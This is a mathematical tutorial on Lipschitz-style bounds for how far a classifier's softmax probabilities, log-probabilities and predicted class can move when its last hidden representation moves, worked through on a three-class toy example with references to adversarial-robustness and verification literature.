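# How far a classifier's output can move when its hidden representation moves: Lipschitz-style bounds

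## What a classifier computes after its last hidden layer, and what a sensitivity bound says

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, and returns a probability for each class. Its last hidden layer produces a vector of numbers, the last hidden representation, which two short steps then turn into the probabilities. Both steps have explicit formulas, so if the representation moves by a known distance, we can calculate a limit on how far the probabilities move, called a sensitivity bound. In the usual form of this bound, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Rudolf Lipschitz introduced this form in an 1864 study of Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability. One can use such a bound to prove that a slightly altered image keeps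 its label, or to cap the effect of an edit to a language model's internal state.

### Three maps in a row

The calculation splits into three maps:

- input to representation: x → h(x)
- representation to scores: h → z = Wh + b
- scores to probabilities: z → p = softmax(z), where p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The map from x to h contains nearly all of the network, often dozens of layers, and has no short formula. The step from h to z only multiplies h by the last-layer weight matrix W and adds a constant for each class. W has one row w_j per class, so the class's score, or logit, is z_j = w_j · h + b_j. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which makes the outputs positive and makes them sum to one. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the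 differences between logits.

A language model uses the same last two steps to choose its next token (a word or a piece of one). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) splits such a model into a backbone, which turns the text so far into a hidden representation, and an "unembedding matrix", which turns that representation into logits for softmax. The unembedding matrix is W, and the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. *FlashHead* (Tranheden, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary size of Llama-3.2, a family of small open models, as 128,256. It calls this layer a "classification head" and puts its share of the parameters in current small models at 20% to 60%. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for both supervised classifiers and next-token models. A bound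 on the last two steps therefore applies to both, though a language model repeats the calculation for every token it writes.

A toy classifier small enough to work through by hand can illustrate every bound that follows. It has three classes and a two-dimensional representation, with weight rows w_1 = (2, 0), w_2 = (0, 2) and w_3 = (−1, −1) and bias b = 0. At h = (1, 0.4), the logits are (2, 0.8, −1.4). Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.23 and 0.25, and dividing each by their sum, 9.86, gives the probabilities (0.749, 0.226, 0.025).

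### How to measure a change

Measuring how far a vector has moved requires a norm, which is a rule that gives each vector a length. Three norms are common. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean length) takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ∞-norm takes the largest absolute value. For (3, −4), they give 7, 5 and 4. The lengths can differ far more in high dimensions, so a bound means little unless we know which norm it uses. For example, if every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.1, the change has length 78.4 in the 1-norm, 2.8 in the 2-norm and 0.1 in the ∞-norm.

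The size of a matrix can be measured by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The toy matrix W sends (1, 1), of length 1.41, to (2, 2, −2), of length 3.46. This is a stretch of √6, or about 2.45, and no other direction is stretched more, so √6 is the spectral norm of W. W stretches the direction (1, −1) by a factor of exactly 2.

The Lipschitz constant extends the idea from matrices to functions in general. It is the smallest number L for which

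‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. For the linear step z = Wh + b this number is the spectral norm of W, since b cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

A global constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only the neighbourhood of one point. For a differentiable function, the local constant equals the norm of the matrix of partial derivatives at that point. The global constant is the largest value that the local one reaches or approaches, as Nair (2025) sets out in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, has a global constant of 1/4 because of its steep stretch around t = 0. Near t = 4 the curve is almost flat, and the local constant is about 0.018. The gap can be larger in deep networks. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*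 (2024) notes that a bound on the global constant can grow exponentially with depth while the network's gradients near a given input stay much smaller.

Some functions have no finite global constant. One is standard dot-product self-attention, which a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) uses to mix information between tokens. Its sensitivity grows with the size of its input, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field. It does have local constants. So for a language model, the map from x to h generally needs either a restriction on the inputs or a bound that holds only nearby, while the steps after h need neither.

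### Three outputs that a bound may limit

A classifier's "output" can mean its probabilities, the log-probability of one class, or the predicted class. Bounds exist for all three and are easy to confuse. The table shows the toy representation moved by the same Euclidean distance, 0.28, in two directions.

| h | Logits | Probabilities | Log-probability of class 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4), the start | (2, 0.8, −1.4) | (0.749, 0.226, 0.025) | −3.69 | 1.2 |
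| (1.2, 0.6) | (2.4, 1.2, −1.8) | (0.760, 0.229, 0.011) | −4.47 | 1.2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2, −1.4) | (0.581, 0.390, 0.029) | −3.54 | 0.4 |

Any of the norms above can measure a change in the probabilities. In the 2-norm, the move to (0.8, 0.6) shifts them by 0.235 and the move to (1.2, 0.6) by 0.017. The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j), which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p and is zero only when the two are equal. From the starting probabilities, it is 0.063 for the move to (0.8, 0.6) and 0.006 for the move to (1.2, 0.6). It is not strictly a distance, because swapping p and q changes its value (0.063 becomes 0.070).

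A small change in a probability can be a large change in its logarithm. When h moves to (1.2, 0.6), class 3 loses only 0.014 of probability, but that is more than half of what it had, and its log-probability falls by 0.79. The log-probability of class y is z_y − log Σ_c exp(z_c). *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026), a paper on protecting training data, derives the gradient of its negative, the standard training loss. With the sign reversed, a small rise in z_y raises log p_y by 1 − p_y times as much, and a small rise in any other logit z_c lowers it by p_c times as much. The factor 1 − p_y is almost one when p_y is near zero, which is why the log-probabilities of rare classes are so sensitive. A log-probability can also fall without limit, whereas a probability can never move by more than 1. Language model researchers still mostly work with log-probabilities, because the probability of a sentence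 is a product of token probabilities and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it can be dropped when only the class matters, as *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) does in setting up the search for inputs that flip a prediction. The relevant quantity here is the margin, the gap between the largest logit and a competing one, by default the second largest. The starting margin is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Both moves in the table leave class 1 on top, although the move to (0.8, 0.6) reduces the margin by two thirds.

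The predicted class does not obey a Lipschitz condition, because it stays constant and then jumps. Brau and colleagues point out that "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz. A guarantee about the class therefore gives a distance within which the class cannot change. It does not guarantee that the class is correct. Brau and colleagues add that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the guaranteed neighbourhood.

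### Constants multiply

The composition rule links the three maps. If f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has L_g, then applying f and then g gives a map with Lipschitz constant at most L_g · L_f. This is because f turns an input change of size δ into a change of at most L_f δ, and g multiplies that by at most L_g.

If L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the map from the input to the last hidden representation, then the map from the input to the probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_h times the spectral norm of W times the Lipschitz constant of softmax, which Nair proved is 1/2. Without L_h, the product bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from the representation to the probabilities. *Learning Time in Static Classifiers* (2025) applies this second bound to successive representations. If two of them lie within ε of each other, their probabilities differ by at most ε times the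 spectral norm of W times the softmax constant.

The product is an upper bound but usually not the exact constant, because the direction that one map stretches most may not be the direction to which the next map is most sensitive. In the toy example, W stretches the move to (1.2, 0.6) more than any other move of that length, but the probabilities barely change because the move raises the two leading logits together. W stretches the move to (0.8, 0.6) less, but that move changes the probabilities about thirteen times as much.

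### Where the question came from

Interest in these constants grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted again in 2017), had independently used gradients to evade classifiers in security applications.) To explain the effect, Szegedy and colleagues treated the network as a chain of maps and computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4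 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 793,000. The last factor of 4 belongs to W, so the bound for the layers up to the last hidden representation is about 198,000. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler explanation that needs only one linear unit. If its n weights have average magnitude m, and each input entry moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn, which can be large when there are many inputs, even if each change is too small to see.

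### The worst case and the typical case

The figure of 793,000 for AlexNet is an upper bound, so it limits the worst possible change but does not predict the usual one. Szegedy and colleagues note that a small enough bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

Their experiments show how much the two cases can differ. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes designed for a particular network reduced its accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) later quantified the gap in *Robustness of classifiers*. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long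 as the worst-case change to flip the class, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the worst-case direction. The same ratio holds for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between its classes is flat enough. For a 784-pixel digit, √d is 28.

Small changes that flip the class can exist before any training, so they are not always a defect that a better training procedure would remove. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a convolutional network with random, untrained weights, a single step along the gradient flips a two-class decision with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs x, the length of that step is of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and widths that do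 not grow too much from one layer to the next, so it does not cover every network in use. In the networks it does cover, a small change that flips the class usually exists, even if random noise would hardly ever produce it.

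## The basic bound: from a change in representation to a change in probabilities

Suppose W stays fixed while the last hidden representation moves from h to h′, so that the probabilities move from p to p′. In Euclidean norm,

‖p′ − p‖ ≤ ½ ‖W‖ ‖h′ − h‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. For the toy classifier ‖W‖ is 2.449, and the move from (1, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.6) has length 0.283, so the bound is ½ × 2.449 × 0.283, or 0.346. The probabilities actually move by 0.235.

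Since z′ − z = W(h′ − h), the logits move by at most ‖W‖ ‖h′ − h‖. The remaining step is to bound how far the softmax probabilities move when the logits move. The full proof is short and follows.

### Where the ½ comes from

Recall that log p_i changes at the rate 1 − p_i as its own logit rises, and at the rate −p_j as another logit z_j rises. Multiplying by p_i converts these into rates of change for p_i itself: p_i(1 − p_i) for its own logit and −p_i p_j for any other. Together the rates form a matrix, the softmax Jacobian

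J = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At the toy classifier's starting point, where p = (0.749, 0.226, 0.025), it looks like this:

| | per unit of z_1 | per unit of z_2 | per unit of z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in p_1 | 0.188 | −0.169 | −0.019 |
| change in p_2 | −0.169 | 0.175 | −0.006 |
| change in p_3 | −0.019 | −0.006 | 0.024 |

Apart from rounding, every row sums to zero, because raising all the logits together changes nothing. The matrix is also symmetric, and for a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues the spectral norm is the largest value that vᵀJv takes over vectors v of length 1. Written out,

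vᵀJv = Σ_i p_i v_i² − (Σ_i p_i v_i)².

The right-hand side is the variance of a random variable that takes the value v_i with probability p_i, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out in its proof. A variance is never negative, so J has no negative eigenvalues.

Let m and M be the smallest and largest entries of v. The variance is at most the mean squared distance from any fixed number, including the midpoint of m and M. Every entry lies within (M − m)/2 of that midpoint, so the variance is at most (M − m)²/4. If v has length 1, then M − m is at most √2, which it reaches when one entry is 1/√2, another is −1/√2 and the rest are zero. The variance is therefore at most (√2)²/4 = ½.

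To extend this from infinitesimal to finite changes, we move the logits in a straight line from z to z′. The total change in the probabilities is the average of J along the line, multiplied by z′ − z. Every J on the line has norm at most ½, so their average does too, and ‖p′ − p‖ ≤ ½ ‖z′ − z‖. Substituting the limit on ‖z′ − z‖ gives the basic bound.

The proof also shows that softmax is most sensitive when two classes share nearly all the probability equally and the change raises one of their logits while lowering the other.

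A second proof uses Gershgorin's theorem instead of variances. By this theorem, every eigenvalue of a matrix is at most as far from some diagonal entry as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For J, the diagonal entry and this sum are both p_i(1 − p_i), so every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 2p_i(1 − p_i) for some class i. This upper limit is largest when p_i = ½, where it equals ½. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses this proof and adds that with a very large number d of classes the probabilities are roughly equal, which would reduce the constant to about 2/d. However, this reduction applies only to near-uniform outputs. A language model that gives two next words a probability of about ½ each has a sensitivity close to ½, however large its vocabulary is.

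### How the constant came down from 1

For years the literature mostly used a constant of 1. The usual reference is Gao and Pavel (2017), *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*. They bounded the same variance by dropping the squared mean, (Σ p_i v_i)², since subtracting it can only make the total smaller. The remaining term, Σ p_i v_i², approaches 1 when one class has almost all the probability and v points along that class. But the dropped term is then also close to 1, so the true variance is close to 0. Their bound is therefore correct but twice as large as it needs to be. Nair lists eight later papers that also used 1, and one from 2022 that gave ¼.

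The value ¼ is too small. Take two classes with equal logits, and raise one logit by 0.1 while lowering the other by 0.1. The logits move by 0.1414 and the probabilities by 0.0705, a ratio of 0.498. (No single entry of J can exceed ¼, which may be how the number arose.)

In July 2025, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues proved the bound of ½ for the Euclidean norm in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*. In October, Nair proved it for all norms of the form (Σ|x_i|^r)^(1/r) with r ≥ 1, including the 1-norm, the 2-norm and, as a limit, the ∞-norm, in a paper that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Nair's proof starts with the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. The most a matrix can stretch a vector is its largest column sum of absolute values in the 1-norm and its largest row sum of absolute values in the ∞-norm. For J, both equal the largest value of 2p_i(1 − p_i), which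 is at most ½. An interpolation inequality then extends the bound to every norm in between.

Nair also showed that no smaller constant works. In the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, J reaches ½ whenever some class has a probability of exactly ½. In the 2-norm with three or more classes, reaching ½ would require the probabilities (½, ½, 0, …, 0). Softmax cannot produce these because an exponential is never zero, so J can only approach ½. Nair criticizes Yudin and colleagues for overlooking this, but it doesn't affect the bound. In Nair's example, two logits equal 0 and eight equal −20. Moving them by 0.0001 in the most sensitive direction gives a ratio of output change to input change of 0.49999995.

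Halving the Lipschitz constant used for softmax can decide whether a guarantee applies. One algorithm for two-player games with a payoff matrix A passes each player's strategy through softmax twice per step, and it provably converges if each step shrinks distances. Showing this with a constant of 1 requires a regularization strength above ‖A‖, but Nair uses ½ and needs only a strength above ‖A‖/2.

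### Temperature and sigmoid outputs

Many systems multiply the logits by a number λ, the inverse temperature, before softmax. A large λ concentrates the probability on the leading class and a small one spreads it out. The Jacobian becomes λ(diag(p) − ppᵀ), so the constant becomes λ/2 and the basic bound becomes

‖p′ − p‖ ≤ (λ/2) ‖W‖ ‖h′ − h‖.

Sampling from a language model at temperature 0.5 means λ = 2, which doubles the bound. As λ grows, softmax approaches a rule that puts all the probability on the largest logit. That rule satisfies no Lipschitz condition, so the constant must grow without limit.

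Some classifiers instead use a separate sigmoid for each class, usually because an input can belong to several classes. Each output then depends only on its own logit, so the sigmoid's constant of ¼ replaces the ½ and the bound is ¼ ‖W‖ ‖h′ − h‖. Luo and colleagues note that earlier papers had reported a constant of 1 for the sigmoid too.

The two constants agree in the two-class case. There, softmax gives p_1 = 1/(1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2))), a sigmoid of the difference between the logits. That difference changes by at most √2 times the Euclidean change in the logits, and the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼. Since p_2 changes by the same amount as p_1 in the opposite direction, the Euclidean change in the output is √2 times the change in p_1, which gives a bound of √2 · ¼ · √2 = ½.

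### How near real networks come to the worst case

Nair tested how close real networks come to the maximum ratio of ½ between the change in softmax's output and the change in its input. The test collected the inputs to softmax in several networks, added small random changes, and recorded the largest ratio. Only one test measured the softmax at the end of a classifier. It used ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 25,000 images, and the ratios stayed well below ½. The other vision and language tests measured the softmax inside attention, which turns scores into weights over tokens. The ratios for three sizes of Vision Transformer (ViT) also stayed below ½. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, the largest ratio was 0.4995 for the language model Qwen3-8B and 0.4999 for GPT-2.

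The low values for ResNet-50 partly reflect the method. A random change to hundreds of logits rarely points in the worst direction, so the largest measured ratio can be far below the largest that exists. Attention often has fewer options. The second token of a prompt, for example, can attend only to itself and the first, and with two options a random change has a good chance of being close to the worst one. The same explanation fits Nair's test on CartPole, a simulated balancing task with two actions, where λ was 4, the theoretical limit was 2 and the largest measured ratio was 1.9996. These tests therefore confirm that near-worst cases occur in working language models, at least inside attention, but they provide little evidence of how often an image classifier's output comes close to the limit.

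### The bound in use, and what it assumes

*Learning Time in Static Classifiers* relies on the basic bound to argue that predictions change smoothly over a video. The method trains one linear layer on features from a frozen image network. The paper takes the Lipschitz constant of softmax to be at most 1, so if the features change by at most ε between consecutive frames, the probabilities change by at most ‖W‖ ε. Using the constant ½ would halve this bound without changing the method. Still, the proof assumes that ε is small and does not bound ‖W‖. The training loss also penalizes the squared change between successive outputs, which encourages smoothness directly.

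The derivation requires the step from h to z to be linear. If a model normalizes its hidden state just before the last matrix, as many language models do, h must be the vector after normalization. If the change is measured before normalization, the bound needs an extra factor for that step. The derivation also requires W to stay fixed, because a change in W can change the logits even when h does not change.

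The norms have to match, so the spectral norm goes with Euclidean length on both sides. Measuring h′ − h in the ∞-norm instead could make the bound 64 times too small for a representation with 4,096 entries. The ∞-norm has its own version of the bound, in which ‖W‖ is the largest row sum of absolute values. For the toy classifier that sum is 2, and the largest entry of h′ − h is 0.2, so no single probability can move by more than ½ × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The largest actual move is 0.168.

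With a large vocabulary, the choice of norm can determine whether the bound is useful. Two probability vectors are never more than √2 (about 1.414) apart in Euclidean distance, so any larger Euclidean bound is vacuous. Suppose that each of the 128,256 logits of a Llama-3.2 model moves by at most 0.1. The Euclidean length of the change can be up to 35.8, and the Euclidean bound is half of that, 17.9, which is far above √2. The ∞-norm bound is half the largest change in any logit, so no token's probability can move by more than 0.05.

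The variance argument gives a useful Euclidean bound in such cases. For any change v in the logits, ‖Jv‖² is at most ‖J‖ times vᵀJv. The first factor is at most ½, and the second is a variance, so it is at most R²/4, where R is the gap between the largest and smallest entries of v. So ‖p′ − p‖ ≤ R/(2√2), regardless of the number of classes. In the Llama example, R is at most 0.2, so the probabilities move by at most 0.071.

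### Three ways to tighten the bound

The simplest refinement is to multiply W by the actual change in h before taking the length:

‖p′ − p‖ ≤ ½ ‖W(h′ − h)‖.

In the toy example, W(h′ − h) is (−0.4, 0.4, 0), with length 0.566, so the bound falls from 0.346 to 0.283. The general bound is higher because it allows for a move in the direction that W stretches most, (1, 1), while this move is along (−1, 1).

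The refined bound is useful when we know the difference h′ − h but not h and h′ themselves. Anyone who knows h, h′ and W can compute both sets of probabilities and needs no bound. But if someone plans to add a fixed vector to the representation of every input, one calculation of the refined bound covers all the inputs, including those not yet seen. The general bound requires only the length of the move, so it covers every direction at once.

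The next refinement removes a part of W that has no effect on the probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of W adds the same number to every logit, which does not change the softmax output. We can therefore subtract the average row from each row without changing any probability. The average row of the toy matrix is (⅓, ⅓). Subtracting it lowers the spectral norm from 2.449 to 2.309 and the general bound from 0.346 to 0.327. Centring can never raise the norm, because it is an orthogonal projection, which cannot lengthen a vector.

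Centring helps only a little here because the toy rows already nearly sum to zero. If we added (100, 0) to each row, the classifier would behave identically, but its spectral norm would be about 174 and its general bound 24.6. Centring the rows would bring the bound back to 0.327. Training does not necessarily remove such an offset. The gradient of the usual loss for row w_j is (p_j − y_j)h, where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row unchanged.

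The last refinement replaces the ½ with the actual norm of J, which is often much smaller. Yudin and colleagues proved that if p_1 and p_2 are the two largest probabilities, then

‖J‖ ≤ p_1(1 − p_1 + p_2).

This limit is never worse than the one from Gershgorin's theorem, 2p_1(1 − p_1), because p_2 cannot exceed 1 − p_1. At the toy starting point, the exact norm is 0.351, the new limit is 0.357 and Gershgorin's is 0.376. For a confident model with p_1 = 0.99, the new limit is at most 0.02, about a twenty-fifth of the global constant. The limit is also small for very undecided models. With n equally likely classes, it equals the exact norm, 1/n, while Gershgorin's is nearly twice that. On attention weights from a large Vision Transformer, Yudin and colleagues found that their limit exceeded the exact norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for Gershgorin's.

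The norm of J at the starting point applies only to infinitesimal moves, because J changes as the probabilities change. For the toy move, the starting norm of 0.357 gives 0.357 × 0.566 = 0.202, which is less than the true change of 0.235 and so is not a bound. During the move, the probabilities become less concentrated on one class and more sensitive to further changes in the representation, and the norm rises to 0.470 by the end. A valid calculation must use the largest norm on the path, which gives 0.470 × 0.566 = 0.266.

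If we know the whole path, we can multiply J by the change in the logits before measuring length. The bound then accounts for direction in softmax as well as in W. The table compares the bounds for two moves of equal length.

| Quantity | Move to (0.8, 0.6) | Move to (1.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| General bound | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| General bound, rows centred | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Actual direction through W, rows centred | 0.283 | 0.327 |
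| The same, with the largest local limit on ‖J‖ in place of ½ | 0.266 | 0.233 |
| Largest length of J times the logit change on the path | 0.264 | 0.025 |
| True change | 0.235 | 0.017 |

For the move to (0.8, 0.6), which shifts probability between the two leading classes, even the general bound is less than one and a half times the actual change. For the move to (1.2, 0.6), it is about twenty times too large. The steps before the last one don't tighten it much, because a bound that treats all directions in logit space alike cannot account for the two leading logits rising together.

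### Why a distance in h means nothing without W

Replacing h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the logits unchanged because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, so the probabilities are unchanged too. But the distance between two representations changes from ‖h′ − h‖ to ‖A(h′ − h)‖, which can be almost any size depending on A.

For instance, suppose we multiply the first coordinate of the toy representation by 10 and divide the first column of W by 10. The length of the move to (0.8, 0.6) rises from 0.283 to 2.01, but the spectral norm of W only falls from 2.449 to 2.237, because the second column is unchanged. The general bound therefore rises from 0.346 to 2.25, well above the vacuous level of 1.414, even though the classifier behaves exactly as before. Multiplying all coordinates by the same number would leave the bound unchanged, since the spectral norm would shrink by the same factor.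 Unequal scaling, or more generally any A that distorts shapes, changes the bound.

The refined bound does not depend on the coordinates chosen for h, because W(h′ − h) is the change in the logits. The general bound can never be lower, because the product ‖WA⁻¹‖ ‖A(h′ − h)‖ is always at least ‖W(h′ − h)‖. If the columns of W are linearly independent, choosing A = (WᵀW)^½ makes the two equal. In those coordinates, the distance between two representations equals the distance between their logits.

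So if we know only that two hidden states are 3 apart, and nothing about W, we can't infer how different the outputs are. Cosine similarity doesn't solve this problem, because uniform scaling leaves it unchanged but a general A can change it. Some movements of h don't affect the logits at all, however large they are. In ResNet-50, h has 2,048 numbers and there are usually 1,000 classes, so h can move this way in at least 1,048 independent directions.

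Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, raised a related complaint about the common practice in image processing of comparing images by the distance between their activations in a pretrained network. The choice of layer and the weights used to combine layers are both arbitrary. They instead measure how much a training step that changes the output for one input would also change it for the other. This amounts to weighting each activation by how much the neurons that use it influence the output. Like ‖W(h′ − h)‖, the measure takes the later weights into account, but it still depends on how the network is parameterized. They suggest using natural gradients to remove that dependence.

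### Interval bounds on each probability

Research on verification, which tries to prove properties of a network for every input in a region, developed a different kind of bound. It starts from a range for each logit and derives a range for each probability, with no Lipschitz constant. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, begin from the form

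p_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠1} exp(z_j − z_1)).

The probability p_1 falls when any difference z_j − z_1 rises. Substituting the largest possible value of each difference into the formula therefore gives a lower bound on p_1, and substituting the smallest gives an upper bound.

Suppose the toy representation moves by at most 0.283 in an unknown direction. Then z_1 stays within 0.566 of 2, z_2 within 0.566 of 0.8, and z_3 within 0.4 of −1.4. Combining the extremes of these ranges shows that p_1, which starts at 0.749, stays between 0.495 and 0.901. With the same information, the general Euclidean bound guarantees only that p_1 stays at or above 0.403, and it gives no upper limit below 1. The interval method also bounds rises and falls separately, whereas a norm gives one number for both.

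Interval bounds also work well with large vocabularies. If every logit moves by at most 0.1, the odds of any one token change by a factor of at most exp(0.2), so a token with a probability of 0.5 stays between 0.450 and 0.550. Interval bounds can also provide a limit on the probabilities throughout a region, which the local refinement lacks. If p_1 is guaranteed to stay above 0.95 throughout the region, then ‖J‖ stays below 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 there, so 0.095 can safely replace ½.

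Wei and colleagues start from constant limits like these, but a verifier usually needs limits that vary with the logits, so that it can combine them with limits on the rest of the network and solve for the worst case. Earlier verifiers for transformers used straight-line limits on softmax. Wei and colleagues derived curved limits that are provably tighter in several cases, and straight-line limits that are tangents to those curves. On a medium-sized attention network for handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 5/256, verification succeeded for 30.0% of 500 test images with the older limits and 71.6% with the best of the new tangents. For a transformer that classifies film reviews, the share rose only from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest change tested. The curved limits are slower than the straight lines, taking about 92 seconds per image instead of 11 in a separate test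 on groups of five classifiers for handwritten digits.

Bounding each logit separately makes the interval wider than necessary. To reach the bottom of the toy interval, z_1 would have to fall by its maximum while z_2 and z_3 rose by theirs, and no single move of h does all of that. Wei and colleagues' formula can also use tighter ranges for the differences between logits, when these are available. Here z_2 − z_1 can change by at most 0.8, rather than the 1.13 allowed by the separate ranges, and z_3 − z_1 by at most 0.894. The interval for p_1 then narrows to between 0.571 and 0.870. Its lower end is now above one half, so class 1 remains the predicted class for every move of that length.

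## When the predicted class cannot change: margins and differences between last-layer weights

The interval calculation showed that the toy classifier still predicts class 1 after any move of the representation up to 0.283. The prediction actually stays the same for any move shorter than 0.424. That distance is easier to find than bounds on the probabilities, because softmax does not change which class ranks first.

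### The certified radius in representation space

Let c be the predicted class at h, and j any other class. A move from h to h′ changes the gap z_c − z_j by (w_c − w_j) · (h′ − h). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths. The gap therefore shrinks by at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ ‖h′ − h‖, and class j cannot catch up while

‖h′ − h‖ < (z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖.

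Class c stays on top if this holds for every rival, so the certified radius is the smallest of the ratios:

r = min over j ≠ c of (z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖.

For the toy classifier at h = (1, 0.4), there are two rivals to check.

| Rival | Logit gap | w_1 − w_j | Length of w_1 − w_j | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1.2 | (2, −2) | 2.828 | 0.424 |
| Class 3 | 3.4 | (3, 1) | 3.162 | 1.075 |

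If h can be any vector, no larger radius is valid. The points where classes c and j tie form a hyperplane, and the ratio is the distance from h to it. From (1, 0.4) the nearest tie is at (0.7, 0.7), where the logits are (1.4, 1.4, −1.4), and any further step in the same direction puts class 2 ahead. If the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the nearest tie may lie at a point that no input can produce. The radius is then still valid, but a larger one might be too.

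The smallest move of h that produces a tie is not always toward the class with the second-largest logit. At h = (1, −0.3), the logits in the toy example are (2, −0.6, −0.7), so class 2 is second. But the tie with class 2 is 0.919 away and the tie with class 3 is 0.854 away, because w_3 differs more from w_1 than w_2 does. A program that checks only the second-largest logit would give too large a radius. For a language model that always writes the most likely token, the program must check every other token in the vocabulary.

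Only differences between rows of W appear in the formula, so adding the same vector to every row does not change r, and the rows don't need to be centred first. Multiplying W and b by 10 doesn't change r either, because the gaps and the weight differences both grow tenfold.

We divide r by L_h to get a radius in input space, so the class cannot change while the input moves by less than r / L_h. If the toy classifier sat on top of a network with L_h = 5, its input radius would be 0.424 / 5, or about 0.085. The hard part is usually finding an L_h that is both valid and small.

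### Two certificates and the square root of 2

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave two formulas for the input radius. The first treats everything up to the logits as one map with Lipschitz constant L_z, and otherwise needs only the margin:

margin / (√2 L_z).

The second is r / L_h, with the last layer split off and its weight differences used directly.

The factor of √2 arises because the leading logit can fall while a rival rises. When the input moves by δ, the vector of logits moves by a Euclidean distance of at most L_z δ. If the leading logit falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (L_z δ)², so a + b is largest when both equal L_z δ/√2. The gap therefore closes by at most √2 L_z δ. The factor depends on the norm. In the general version that Brau and colleagues give, it is 2 if the ∞-norm measures both the inputs and the logits,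 since each logit can then move by the full bound at once.

If we know L_z only as the product ‖W‖ L_h, the second formula is never worse. The difference w_c − w_j equals Wᵀ times a vector with 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and Wᵀ stretches it by at most ‖W‖, so ‖w_c − w_j‖ is at most √2 ‖W‖. Every denominator in the second formula is therefore at most the denominator in the first, and every numerator is at least the margin. For the toy classifier, the first formula gives 1.2 / (√2 × 2.449) = 0.346 in representation space and 0.069 in input space, while the second gives 0.424 and 0.085. The first formula gives smaller values because it uses ‖W‖, which measures the stretch along (1, 1), whereas the nearest tie lies along (−1, 1).

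The order can reverse if we calculate L_z for the whole network at once. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the toy representation that the earlier layers amplify by a factor of 100 and that has weight zero for all three classes. The logits and L_z stay the same, but L_h rises to at least 100, so the second formula falls to 0.0042 or less.

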